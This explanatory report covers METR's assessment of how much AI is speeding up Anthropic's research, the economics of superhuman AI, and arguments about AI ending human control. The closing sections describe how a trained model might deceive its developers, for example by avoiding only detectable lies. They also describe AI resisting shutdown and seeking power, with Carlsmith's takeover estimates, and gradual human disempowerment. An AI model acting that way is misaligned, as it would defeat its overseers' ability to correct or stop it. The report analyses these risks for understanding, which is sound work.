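| 1.9 | Best estimate from the AECI | 1.7 |
| 2 | METR's central judgement | 1.8 |
| 2.8 | High end of the AECI interval | 2.4 |
| 3 | High end of METR's judgement | 2.6 |

These figures are rough because the 80% describes October 2026, while the AECI figure covers a whole year. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. A hiring spree, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration, as Rodriguez explains, but they don't account for how long it has lasted.

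METR also looked for anything that might soon stop progress, and found no sign that limits on algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would do so in the next 12 months. It is not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information. The finding is also narrower than some of the alarmed reactions suggest, because progress can continue for a year without getting faster.

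### Reasons to doubt the estimate

The biggest difficulty is that outsiders can't check most of the argument. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including METR's analysis of the bottlenecks and most of its reasoning for the 80%. METR could disclose only that Anthropic had made cuts and whether METR's findings depended on the removed material. METR admits that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than METR would like.

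Publishing the hidden evidence might not have settled the matter either. METR writes that much of it has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to fit it together. The rise in the AECI therefore deserves more trust than the claim about its cause. METR published the trend in the index, but for the cause readers have only METR's word, which carries some weight given its access and record but doesn't replace the evidence itself.

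The figure of 1.9 may also be too high because it is measured against Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025, and METR lists reasons to think that growth was unusually slow. If a normal pace would have been 20% faster than the one METR used, the speed-up falls to about 1.6.

Thomas, in *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, adds that METR's estimate varied by more than the confidence interval when it tried different methods of calculation. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 therefore covers only part of the uncertainty, namely how much the result might vary by chance if the chosen method is right.

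The AECI, like Epoch's index, favours tasks that are easy to check. METR doesn't know how far the acceleration extends to broader and vaguer work. This may be why its findings look so different from those of Ramez Naam, who found much slower growth on real research tasks at OpenAI. Anthropic's models could be improving faster than before on well-defined work but at the old pace on messy work. Data as detailed as OpenAI's would help to test this, but Naam complains in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Anthropic hasn't published any.

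METR says it may also have underestimated the acceleration if it gave too little weight to signs that some growth rates have recently increased again, or to cases where the AECI rose more slowly than a model's real-world usefulness.

*Over eight months of progress in two*, an outside analysis of the jump in the AECI at Claude Mythos Preview, had suggested two less dramatic explanations. The jump might have come from a one-off increase in model size, in which case later models would return to a slower pace. Leaks had described Mythos as the first of a new tier of models, larger than the Opus models. Or Anthropic might have tuned its models more closely to its own tests than to Epoch's. METR's findings count against the first explanation more than the second, since training compute did not grow unusually fast and the later models kept up the new pace.

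### The threshold Anthropic set for itself

The difference between a speed-up of 1.9 and one of 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains the version of the policy that took effect in July. Anthropic reaches the threshold when it sees or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research is a plausible cause. By then it plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely.

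In August, Anthropic's public *Risk Report* (2026) stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But the private version also described a speed-up above 2 as plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

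In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as its main assessment, METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, and concludes that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. A cybersecurity commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but had become less confident over the summer because its best task-based tests had saturated.

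By early November Anthropic had moved closer to METR's view. It wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and has not seen the uncut version. She thinks the public evidence shows that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied to METR on 5 November in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, though "it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic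 would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stands against its policy.

His argument about a roadmap is reasonable. If some technique really has doubled Anthropic's pace, publishing it could double everyone else's. But the same reasoning would let a company hide evidence when the evidence is most alarming, and an outside reviewer with full access can only partly make up for that.

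The threshold of 2 is also hard to apply because the speed-up is hard to measure. METR spent eleven weeks with better data than any outsider had ever had, and could only narrow the speed-up to between 1.3 and 3. A company could nearly always find a defensible calculation that put it on whichever side of 2 it preferred. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set its highest level for self-improvement at a much larger effect, a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. That would be obvious without precise measurement, but by then there would be much less time to react.

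### Why researchers' own estimates are weak

In informal Slack polls at Anthropic, users of the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That is about twice what staff had said of Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People answered them quickly, and one person's gain doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

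The best-known reason for caution is METR's own 2025 experiment, which Becker, Rush and colleagues describe in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large public software projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. The programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

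The trial shows that skilled people can use a tool for weeks and be wrong about whether it helps. This is probably because AI makes work feel easier, and people confuse that with finishing sooner. They may also overlook the time they spend waiting for the model or correcting it. The trial used models from early 2025, so it doesn't show that AI slows programmers down today.

METR reported newer data in February 2026. Programmers from the first trial now took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% less, though both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had kept some tasks out of the study to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. The tasks on which AI helps most were therefore the most likely to be missing. As reported gains grew, fewer people were willing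 to work without AI, which made it harder to run the kind of trial that had shown self-reports to be unreliable.

Companies' surveys of their own staff have further problems. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report cited one such survey to argue that its model could not yet automate research. METR reviewed the survey and objected to the small sample, the coarse answer choices and the way the questions were framed. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's reassuring conclusion, but because of other evidence.

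Counting what people produce avoids relying on how productive they feel, but it can also mislead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because a line of code that a model writes may be worth less than one that a person would have taken the time to write.

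The 2025 trial offers a rough way to discount the 12-fold claim. Programmers in the trial thought they were working at 1.25 times their normal speed when they were working at about 0.84 times, so they overestimated by a factor of 1.5. The same error would reduce 12 to 8, which is still very large, but the error may not stay the same size when the claimed speedup is ten times larger. People who say "12 times" are also estimating how long all that work would take by hand, including much that they would never have started without AI.

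### Can a doubling and a twelvefold gain both be true?

Cotra argues that they can. Her calculation starts from the overall doubling and works back to the speed of the researchers.

1. Models improve through better software and through more training compute. Compute has not sped up, so software progress must more than double for total progress to double. If software had supplied half of the earlier progress, it would have to go three times as fast. If it had supplied two-thirds, 2.5 times would be enough. Cotra uses a range of two to three, because some of the speed-up may not come from AI.
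2. Software research needs experiments as well as people's work. If the two count equally, people's work has to speed up by the square of the gain in software. That gives a range of four to nine.
3. Faster progress also uses up easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra therefore raises her estimate to about ten.

Data from Cunningham and colleagues, in which research effort and software efficiency both tripled each year, illustrate the third step. To double that pace, so that efficiency grew ninefold a year, effort would also have to grow ninefold a year. New staff and chips would supply a threefold increase as before, and AI would have to supply a further threefold increase every year. A lasting doubling would therefore be stronger evidence of AI's usefulness than a short burst.

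The estimate of ten is close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff report, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because each step in the estimate depends on a guess. If we use METR's figure of 1.7 for AI's share and assume that software supplied two-thirds of earlier progress, the square is only a little over four. Cotra says the right figure could be substantially higher or lower than ten.

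Her second step in effect assumes that σ, which measures how easily researchers' work can replace computing power, is 1. If σ were 0.5, research effort could at most double, and the lowest figure in her range would be barely possible. So if METR is right that AI caused most of the speed-up, either extra thinking is replacing experiments more easily than the pessimistic estimates of σ allow, or AI is making each experiment more informative. Either would remove one of the better arguments against an explosion. But this conclusion depends on METR's 80% figure, and Anthropic has withheld most of the evidence for it.

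### How much AI does by itself

Anthropic also measures who does the work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Claude still works under human supervision when it "leads". Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings, so the measure depends on Claude's judgement of its own contribution.

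The share of the work that AI does is different from the speed-up it produces. If 26% of a laboratory's working time disappeared and the rest took as long as before, everything would take 74% of the time, making the staff about 1.35 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require 90% of the human time to disappear. Most of any large gain at Anthropic must therefore come from AI helping with work that people still lead. The staff also told METR that research moves faster mainly because AI assists them, and much less because of work that AI does alone.

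OpenAI made a comparable announcement on 6 September, saying that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People direct the work and, in OpenAI's words, "still set our research priorities". Help Net Security reported that a person had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. A human intern who needed help that often would still be useful, but the name overstates the system's independence. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI aims to build a full AI researcher by March 2028.

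By the companies' descriptions, therefore, people are still in charge of the steps that would have to be automated for AI to improve itself without human help. Agents can now do many individual tasks by themselves, as they did when METR asked them to speed up the training of a small model. But according to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

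*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) tested whether agents could take over more of the research than the engineering. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the models could not have memorised the findings. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome.

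Two papers are a very small sample, and the judges may have been harder to please because they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Both companies have since built stronger models. Still, the agents failed where one would expect, given the poor judgement METR found in its November tests. Writing code is a large part of AI research, and a laboratory that gets it done at almost no cost will move faster, but it still needs someone who can tell whether the result answers the question.

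That could change within the period in question. METR saw some signs that work done entirely by AI would soon play a larger part at Anthropic. If Claude's share of the work keeps growing while people still make the important choices, each extra percentage point will increase the staff's speed more than the last, because less human work will remain to slow them down. By the same calculation as before, going from 26% to 50% would raise their speed from 1.35 times to twice the original, and reaching 90% would raise it to ten times. Reaching 100% would remove the human limit altogether, but the last tenth of the work probably requires the judgement that the agents in Kirgis's test lacked.

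## How fast could superhuman AI change the economy and science?

If AI does acquire that judgement and surpasses people at all mental work, its owner could copy it onto new chips within minutes, but hospitals, courts and building sites would at first be unchanged. Experts disagree widely about how long everything else would take to change. Some think the world economy could double every few years, while in one recent economic model, growth rises by half a percentage point over half a century.

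### From a new method to reorganised work

The best-known case for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They object to treating AI as something like a separate species. In their view, a new ability changes nothing in society until people use it, and it has to go through four stages. The table follows Narayanan's slides on the essay.

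| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | A large language model | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Product | An AI code editor | Trials of whether it helps its users | A model that can do a task may not do it reliably |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning to use it, and safety concerns |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and social norms |

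Better AI mostly speeds up the first stage. At the product stage, a model can pass the bar exam and still be of little use to a law firm, because lawyers' daily work is not like answering exam questions. Adoption depends on people's habits. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, reported in September 2025 that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used its reasoning models on any given day, almost a year after the models' release. Adaptation often requires many people to agree on a change. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the costs of not modernising it are enormous.

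Factories took decades to benefit from electricity for similar reasons. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor that drove the same shafts and belts, and they gained little. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think that slow adoption holds back the first stage, because models have already learned most of what the internet can teach them and now have to learn by doing real work, as self-driving cars did over decades. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* spells out the implication that each round of AI progress must wait until the previous round is in wide use. Mathematical results from 2026 are evidence against this as a general rule, because models learned to solve famous open problems without mathematicians adopting them first. The claim is more plausible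 for work where only experience reveals what the right answer was.

The two authors meant their argument to hold even for AI that improves itself, because a better design can't remove limits outside the system. But in a footnote in the 2025 newsletter, they admit they are more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happens. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the framework "unless and until" there is such a discontinuity. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still expected the transformation to be limited more by the speed of human and organisational change than by progress in capabilities.

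### Workers that a company can copy

The case for explosive growth starts from a limit in the ordinary economy. Firms can keep buying machines, but the number of workers in the world grows slowly, so each extra machine has fewer people available to run it and adds less than the last. If AI can replace workers, firms can spend their profits on AI workers as well as machines, and this limit disappears.

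In a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson defined explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% a year, about ten times the current rate. At 30%, the economy doubles every 2.6 years. According to *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), he tentatively put the chance of explosive growth this century at 30% if sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. So neither estimate supports confidence about the next ten years, although both predate most of the AI progress described so far.

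Erdil and Besiroglu note that each doubling of research effort in the American economy has produced only about 0.32 doublings of productivity. That is far below the 1 that AI software needs to sustain an explosion by itself, but growth in the wider economy doesn't depend on new ideas alone. A firm that doubles its machines and its AI workers should produce about twice as much even with no new ideas, and any new ideas add to that. They calculate that growth would keep accelerating even if doubling all the machines and AI workers raised output by only a little over 60%.

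They then leave new ideas out of the calculation and ask what AI workers would cost. By one estimate, a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second. At 2023 prices, that much computing power cost about $15,000 a year, including chips and electricity. If AI software were as efficient as a brain and society invested at least 20% of its income, copying AI workers at that price would be enough for the economy to grow 30% a year.

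The result depends heavily on the estimate of the brain's computing power. If the true figure is ten times higher, each AI worker costs $150,000, and explosive growth looks unlikely at 2023 prices. However, the cost of computing has been halving about every two and a half years, which would close a tenfold gap in a little over eight years. The calculation also leaves out the robots that AI would need for physical work such as bricklaying. Industrial robots for jobs like spot welding cost around $100,000 each.

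Robots could become copyable too, if they can build more robots along with the factories, mines and power stations that robots need. If such a system could make a complete copy of itself in 2.6 years and did nothing else, it would grow by 30% a year. No existing industry comes close to reproducing itself without people, so this part of the argument requires much better robots as well as better AI.

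Erdil and Besiroglu both worked at Epoch AI when they wrote the review. Epoch AI has since built a larger model, GATE (2025), which connects investment in computing power to the share of tasks AI can do, and that share to output. In its standard settings, growth speeds up well before AI can do every task.

### What economists object to

In a 2021 paper, "Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?", the Nobel-winning economist William Nordhaus devised seven tests for early signs of explosive economic growth. One was whether the share of national income going to the owners of capital was rising towards 100%, as it should be if computers were about to take over production. Most of the tests came out negative, and the trends that did point towards explosive growth were so slow that it would be about a century away.

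In "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" (2024), Daron Acemoglu of MIT estimated how much AI would raise productivity over the next ten years. He reckoned that AI could affect about 20% of tasks and that firms would find it worthwhile to automate about a quarter of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. If AI cuts the cost of each by about 14%, productivity rises by 4.6% × 14%, or roughly 0.7% over the decade, which is less than 0.1 percentage points a year. According to Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his choices and got 0.7 percentage points a year. Acemoglu's calculation concerns AI much like that of 2024, so it doesn't estimate the effect of a system that surpassed everyone.

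In *AI and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones calls it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will raise American growth, which has stayed at about 2% a year for 150 years, through electrification and the computer. But he expects "weak links" to slow the acceleration. For example, a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner's productivity hasn't risen nearly as much, because somebody still has to decide what to calculate.

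How much the weak links matter depends on σ, here the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Jones and Tonetti use a value of 0.3, so doing more of one task does little to make up for doing less of another. In their model, if AI became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of the economy and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by (1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ)).

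| Tasks done with infinite productivity | Gain in GDP at σ = 0.3 | At σ = 0.5 | At σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | under 1% | 2% | 6% |
| All mental work (about a third) | 18% | 50% | 238% |

The estimate that infinitely productive mental work would bring only an 18% gain rests on the strict assumption that the people who used to do this work produce nothing and everyone else carries on as before. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same kind of model but let freed workers and equipment move to the remaining tasks. With full movement, the gain rises to about 78%. An accountant can't become an electrician in a month, so the early gain would probably fall between these figures.

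Jones and Tonetti also simulate the future year by year, allowing automation to produce new ideas that lead to more automation. In one version, machines throughout the economy improve at their historical pace. Growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend. In the other version, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, when incomes are about 2.4 times the old trend. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. Physical limits would prevent this, as with the intelligence explosion.

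The difference between the versions depends on some weak data. To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's research tool list the tasks in an industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one. They call this step "heroic" and label the draft preliminary. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their lower estimate of how much faster machines improve than people drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

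*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement to these bottlenecks, which economists take much more seriously than AI optimists do. The two sides agree on more than readers might expect from their headline numbers. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth eventually explodes if machines can do every task, which is the case Erdil and Besiroglu start from. They differ over how soon machines will take on the last tasks. Jones and Tonetti's examples of these tasks include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

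An AI that surpassed people at all mental work would probably automate physical tasks sooner than the history of automation since 1950 implies, because it could design the robots. For similar reasons, the blogger Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario he discusses from Jones and Tonetti's work. He thinks automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to consider. In the fast version of their model, growth eventually explodes, but for the first decade or two it stays at rates China has already achieved.

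### The slow part of making a drug

Bottlenecks limit any process in the same way they limit Anthropic's staff. If 90% of the work becomes instantaneous and the other 10% takes as long as before, the whole process is only ten times faster.

Drug development has a much larger slow part. In a 2010 article, "How to improve R&D productivity", Steven Paul and colleagues at Eli Lilly gave typical durations for each stage. Laboratory work, from choosing a target in the body to finishing animal tests, took about five and a half years. Trials in people took six and a half years, and the regulator's review and the launch took another year and a half, for a total of 13.5 years.

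| What changes | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.5 years | 1 |
| Laboratory work becomes instantaneous | 8 years | 1.7 times |
| Trials and review also take half as long | 4 years | 3.4 times |
| Everything fits into 16 months | 16 months | 10 times |

The last row isn't impossible. Moderna settled on the design of its covid vaccine within days in January 2020, and the American regulator authorised it that December. But governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, and stages that are normally done in sequence overlapped. The virus was also so common that the trials soon had enough infections to compare. A drug meant to prevent dementia twenty years later can't be tested so quickly unless regulators accept an earlier sign that it works.

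Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted limits of this kind in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace". He wrote that intelligence alone can't overcome the speed of the outside world, missing data, the complexity of some systems, human rules and the laws of physics. He still predicted that powerful AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years, which he called the "compressed 21st century". That is the same tenfold speed-up as in the simple example, and it would start only once powerful AI exists.

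Amodei argued that trials are slow partly because many drugs barely work. Basic statistics supports this, since the number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect. A trial of a drug that works twice as well needs only about a quarter as many patients.

AI could also raise the number of new drugs without making any arrive sooner. In Paul's figures, only about 12% of the drugs that enter human trials reach the market. If AI could pick out the ones that would succeed, the same number of trials would produce about eight times as many medicines. The first of these would still take years to arrive, but medicine would then advance much faster. A tenfold acceleration of biology is therefore more believable over a couple of decades than over the first five years.

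### What firms and workers have done so far

American firms are adopting AI steadily but not explosively in 2026. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August that the share using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months. At that pace, it would take about ten more years to reach 80%. Large firms are ahead. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%.

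Counting users can also exaggerate AI's economic effect. Narayanan cites a survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. That amount of use would raise labour productivity by less than one percentage point.

AI has advanced furthest in programming, and the bottleneck is easy to see there. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (September 2026). Releases would rise by 30% if writing code were about 36% of the work of releasing software and the rest of the work did not speed up. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only 56%. The lack of a matching rise in downloads suggests another limit, since users have only so much time for new software.

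AI's effects on jobs are small overall but visible among young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The title of their update begins "No Widespread Displacement". The effect may have appeared first in this age group because firms find it easier to stop hiring beginners than to replace experienced staff.

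Predictions about particular jobs have a poor record. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would read scans better within five years. But Narayanan points out that forecasters expect the profession to grow for decades. He can't name a skill at which radiologists still beat AI, and suspects that a job is more than a bundle of tasks.

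AI companies' revenue is the best evidence that AI could change the economy quickly. OpenAI's annualised revenue was just over $20 billion in 2025. In September 2026 Axios put it near $70 billion, based on unnamed sources. Reuters, also citing a source, reported that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Together that is only about 0.1% of world output, which is barely visible in national statistics. If it tripled every year, it would reach 10% in about four years, though such growth would be extraordinary for companies of this size.

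### Would a much better system spread faster?

All of this evidence concerns AI that needs a lot of human help. Someone has to find a use for it, connect it to the firm's records, check its work and train the staff. Many of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe come from a shortage of people with the time and skill for this work. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, but an AI that surpassed people at mental work could plan its own installation and write the software for it. A new company could also avoid reorganising by starting with AI workers.

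Some delays would remain. AI as Normal Technology argues that earlier technology has already sped up much of the work that AI takes on, and that the bottlenecks are regulations and other outside constraints. In law, for example, both sides of a dispute can use AI to write longer arguments, leaving their clients no better off. A smarter AI wouldn't change that unless the rules changed too.

Even steady progress in AI could be transformative if, as Noah Smith argues on his blog Noahpinion, productivity jumps once a technology becomes useful enough to adopt. He cites research on electrification and computer-controlled machinery in which each surge ended fairly quickly, and calls these surges "little local Singularities". National figures can look smooth because industries reach the point of adoption in different years. An AI that surpassed people at every kind of mental work might bring many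 industries to that point at about the same time, and their surges would then add up.

Governments could slow AI down or remove obstacles to it. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* recounts a May 2025 debate on this between Eli Lifland and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI 2027*, which Lifland co-wrote, an arms race leads the United States and China to set up special economic zones with fewer of the usual obstacles. Lifland conceded that Kapoor's slower path was plausible but thought it less likely.

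Erdil and Besiroglu also doubt that regulation could prevent explosive growth for decades. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers to keep its industrial methods at home. Smugglers got both out anyway, and Parliament eventually repealed the bans. The comparison is flawed because England welcomed the technology itself and only tried to keep it from foreigners. Rules that limit a technology at home can last much longer. Countries have required doctors to hold licences for well over a century, even though cheaper care would be valuable.

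A transformation within ten years would therefore need several things that we can't predict from today's figures, including capable robots and governments willing to let them work. Without those, superhuman AI could still change software, finance and parts of science within a few years, while construction and medicine changed much more slowly.

AI could cause harm before the slow sectors of the economy catch up. In the working-paper version of his essay, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones points out that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may bring the dangers sooner. Faster growth requires improving nearly every link, while an attacker needs to break only one. Someone with an AI that is superhuman at software could attack the financial system or a virology laboratory even if almost no firms had adopted the technology.

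## Could such a system end human control or human life?

The attacker who needs to break only one link could be the AI itself. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, explains that this would be worse than an ordinary accident because a capable AI with the wrong goals would work against the people trying to stop it. Nuclear contamination, by comparison, is hard to clean up but doesn't try to spread.

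### Why an AI might resist its owners

The argument starts with training, in which a developer can reward what a model does but can't write a goal into its weights. Several goals may fit the same rewarded behaviour. For example, a model penalised for lying may learn only to avoid lies that the developer would detect. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare training with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, which gave people a taste for sweetness, and people then invented sweeteners with almost no energy. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence's goals to be related to its training in a similarly indirect way.

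Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system wouldn't automatically care about people. A program built to lose at chess, for example, doesn't start trying to win as it gets smarter. Bostrom also argues, in his "instrumental convergence thesis", that similar means are useful for very different goals. A system that proves theorems and one that sells shoes could both achieve more with extra money and computing power, and both would fail if somebody shut them down too early.

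The last part of the argument is that a more capable system would get its way. People control the fate of chimpanzees, which are stronger, because people are more intelligent, and a superintelligence might control people's fate for the same reason. Carlsmith finds this comparison suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. People can also decide how to train an AI, whereas chimpanzees had no influence over how humans evolved.

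Each part of the argument leaves room for doubt. The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, but the two might still be closely linked in practice, a point Carlsmith credits to David Chalmers. Developers train models on human writing and reward them for being helpful, so the resulting goals are not random. Gathering resources makes sense only for a system whose goals extend far enough into the future for the resources to be useful. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that nearly right goals would not be enough. They think a superintelligence would pursue its goals so thoroughly that even a small mismatch would leave no room for people, and that developers would get no second attempt. Their conclusion that everyone would die requires every part of the argument to be close to certain.

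### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, instead estimated the probability of each step happening by 2070, assuming the earlier steps had come true. He considered systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
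|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
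| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential. People could survive such an event, so the 5% figure covers permanent loss of control as well as extinction.

Most of Carlsmith's optimism comes from the two steps he puts at 40%. He expects it to be very hard to give a system perfectly safe goals, but he thinks developers might get a long way by training strongly against any power-seeking they can see. Ordinary tests would also reveal many problems, and companies have reasons to fear lawsuits and public anger. On the fifth step, he points out that a trillion dollars of damage, about six times that of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the defeat of all humanity.

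Carlsmith's argument doesn't require an intelligence explosion or a single AI that dominates all the others, so someone who thinks the returns to AI research are too low for runaway progress can still accept its conclusion. Slower progress would give people more time to respond, but it wouldn't remove the danger.

Carlsmith called his estimate highly unstable. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. Setting only the first two steps to 100% gives nearly that much, 9.9%. Companies now sell agents that can plan and write software, so a reader in 2026 might well put both steps close to 100%. But these figures are for a catastrophe by 2070, and the chance within ten years would be lower.

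Some critics think that multiplying the probabilities of many steps makes the final estimate too low. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". People hesitate to give any step more than about 90%, and six steps at 90% come to only 53%, even if each is really almost certain. When judging a later step, people also find it hard to imagine that the earlier ones have already happened. In a world where AI has just done a trillion dollars of damage, many companies and governments must have ignored warnings, which makes further failure more likely than it seems today. Finally, a catastrophe could happen even if one of the steps is false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

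Carlsmith accepts the last criticism, so he treats the product as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two. On the number of steps, he replies that a short argument can hide how many separate things must be true for it to hold. He also redid the calculation with three steps and again got about 5% (65% × 35% × 20%). A version in which every step described things going well gave a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. He admits this is a weak check, because he was already used to his original numbers.

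The bias could be large, since adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of the first five steps raises the result from 5% to 12%. But Carlsmith also gives reasons his estimate might be too high. Most of the people he discusses the subject with are worried about AI, and he suspects that visions of the future as specific as this one are generally wrong.

### Losing control without a fight

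People could also lose control without any AI trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, companies and states have less to lose by ignoring what people want.

Each decision along the way might look sensible. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, who expect competition to push companies to automate their operations and then to prefer dealing with other automated companies, because those deals close faster. A firm that insisted on human approval would lose business. Kulveit and colleagues also quote Paul Christiano's warning that machine learning makes it easier to "get what we can measure". A company might keep raising its sales while nobody noticed that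 its customers were worse off.

Most people could end up powerless even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, so better training would not prevent this. It could happen whether or not a small group used AI to seize power. Even if people still owned the companies and elected the governments, their property and voting rights would mean much less if nobody with the power to enforce them depended on human cooperation. People have kept some control over corporations that are far richer and better informed than any individual, but those corporations have always consisted of people who could strike, resign or refuse an order.

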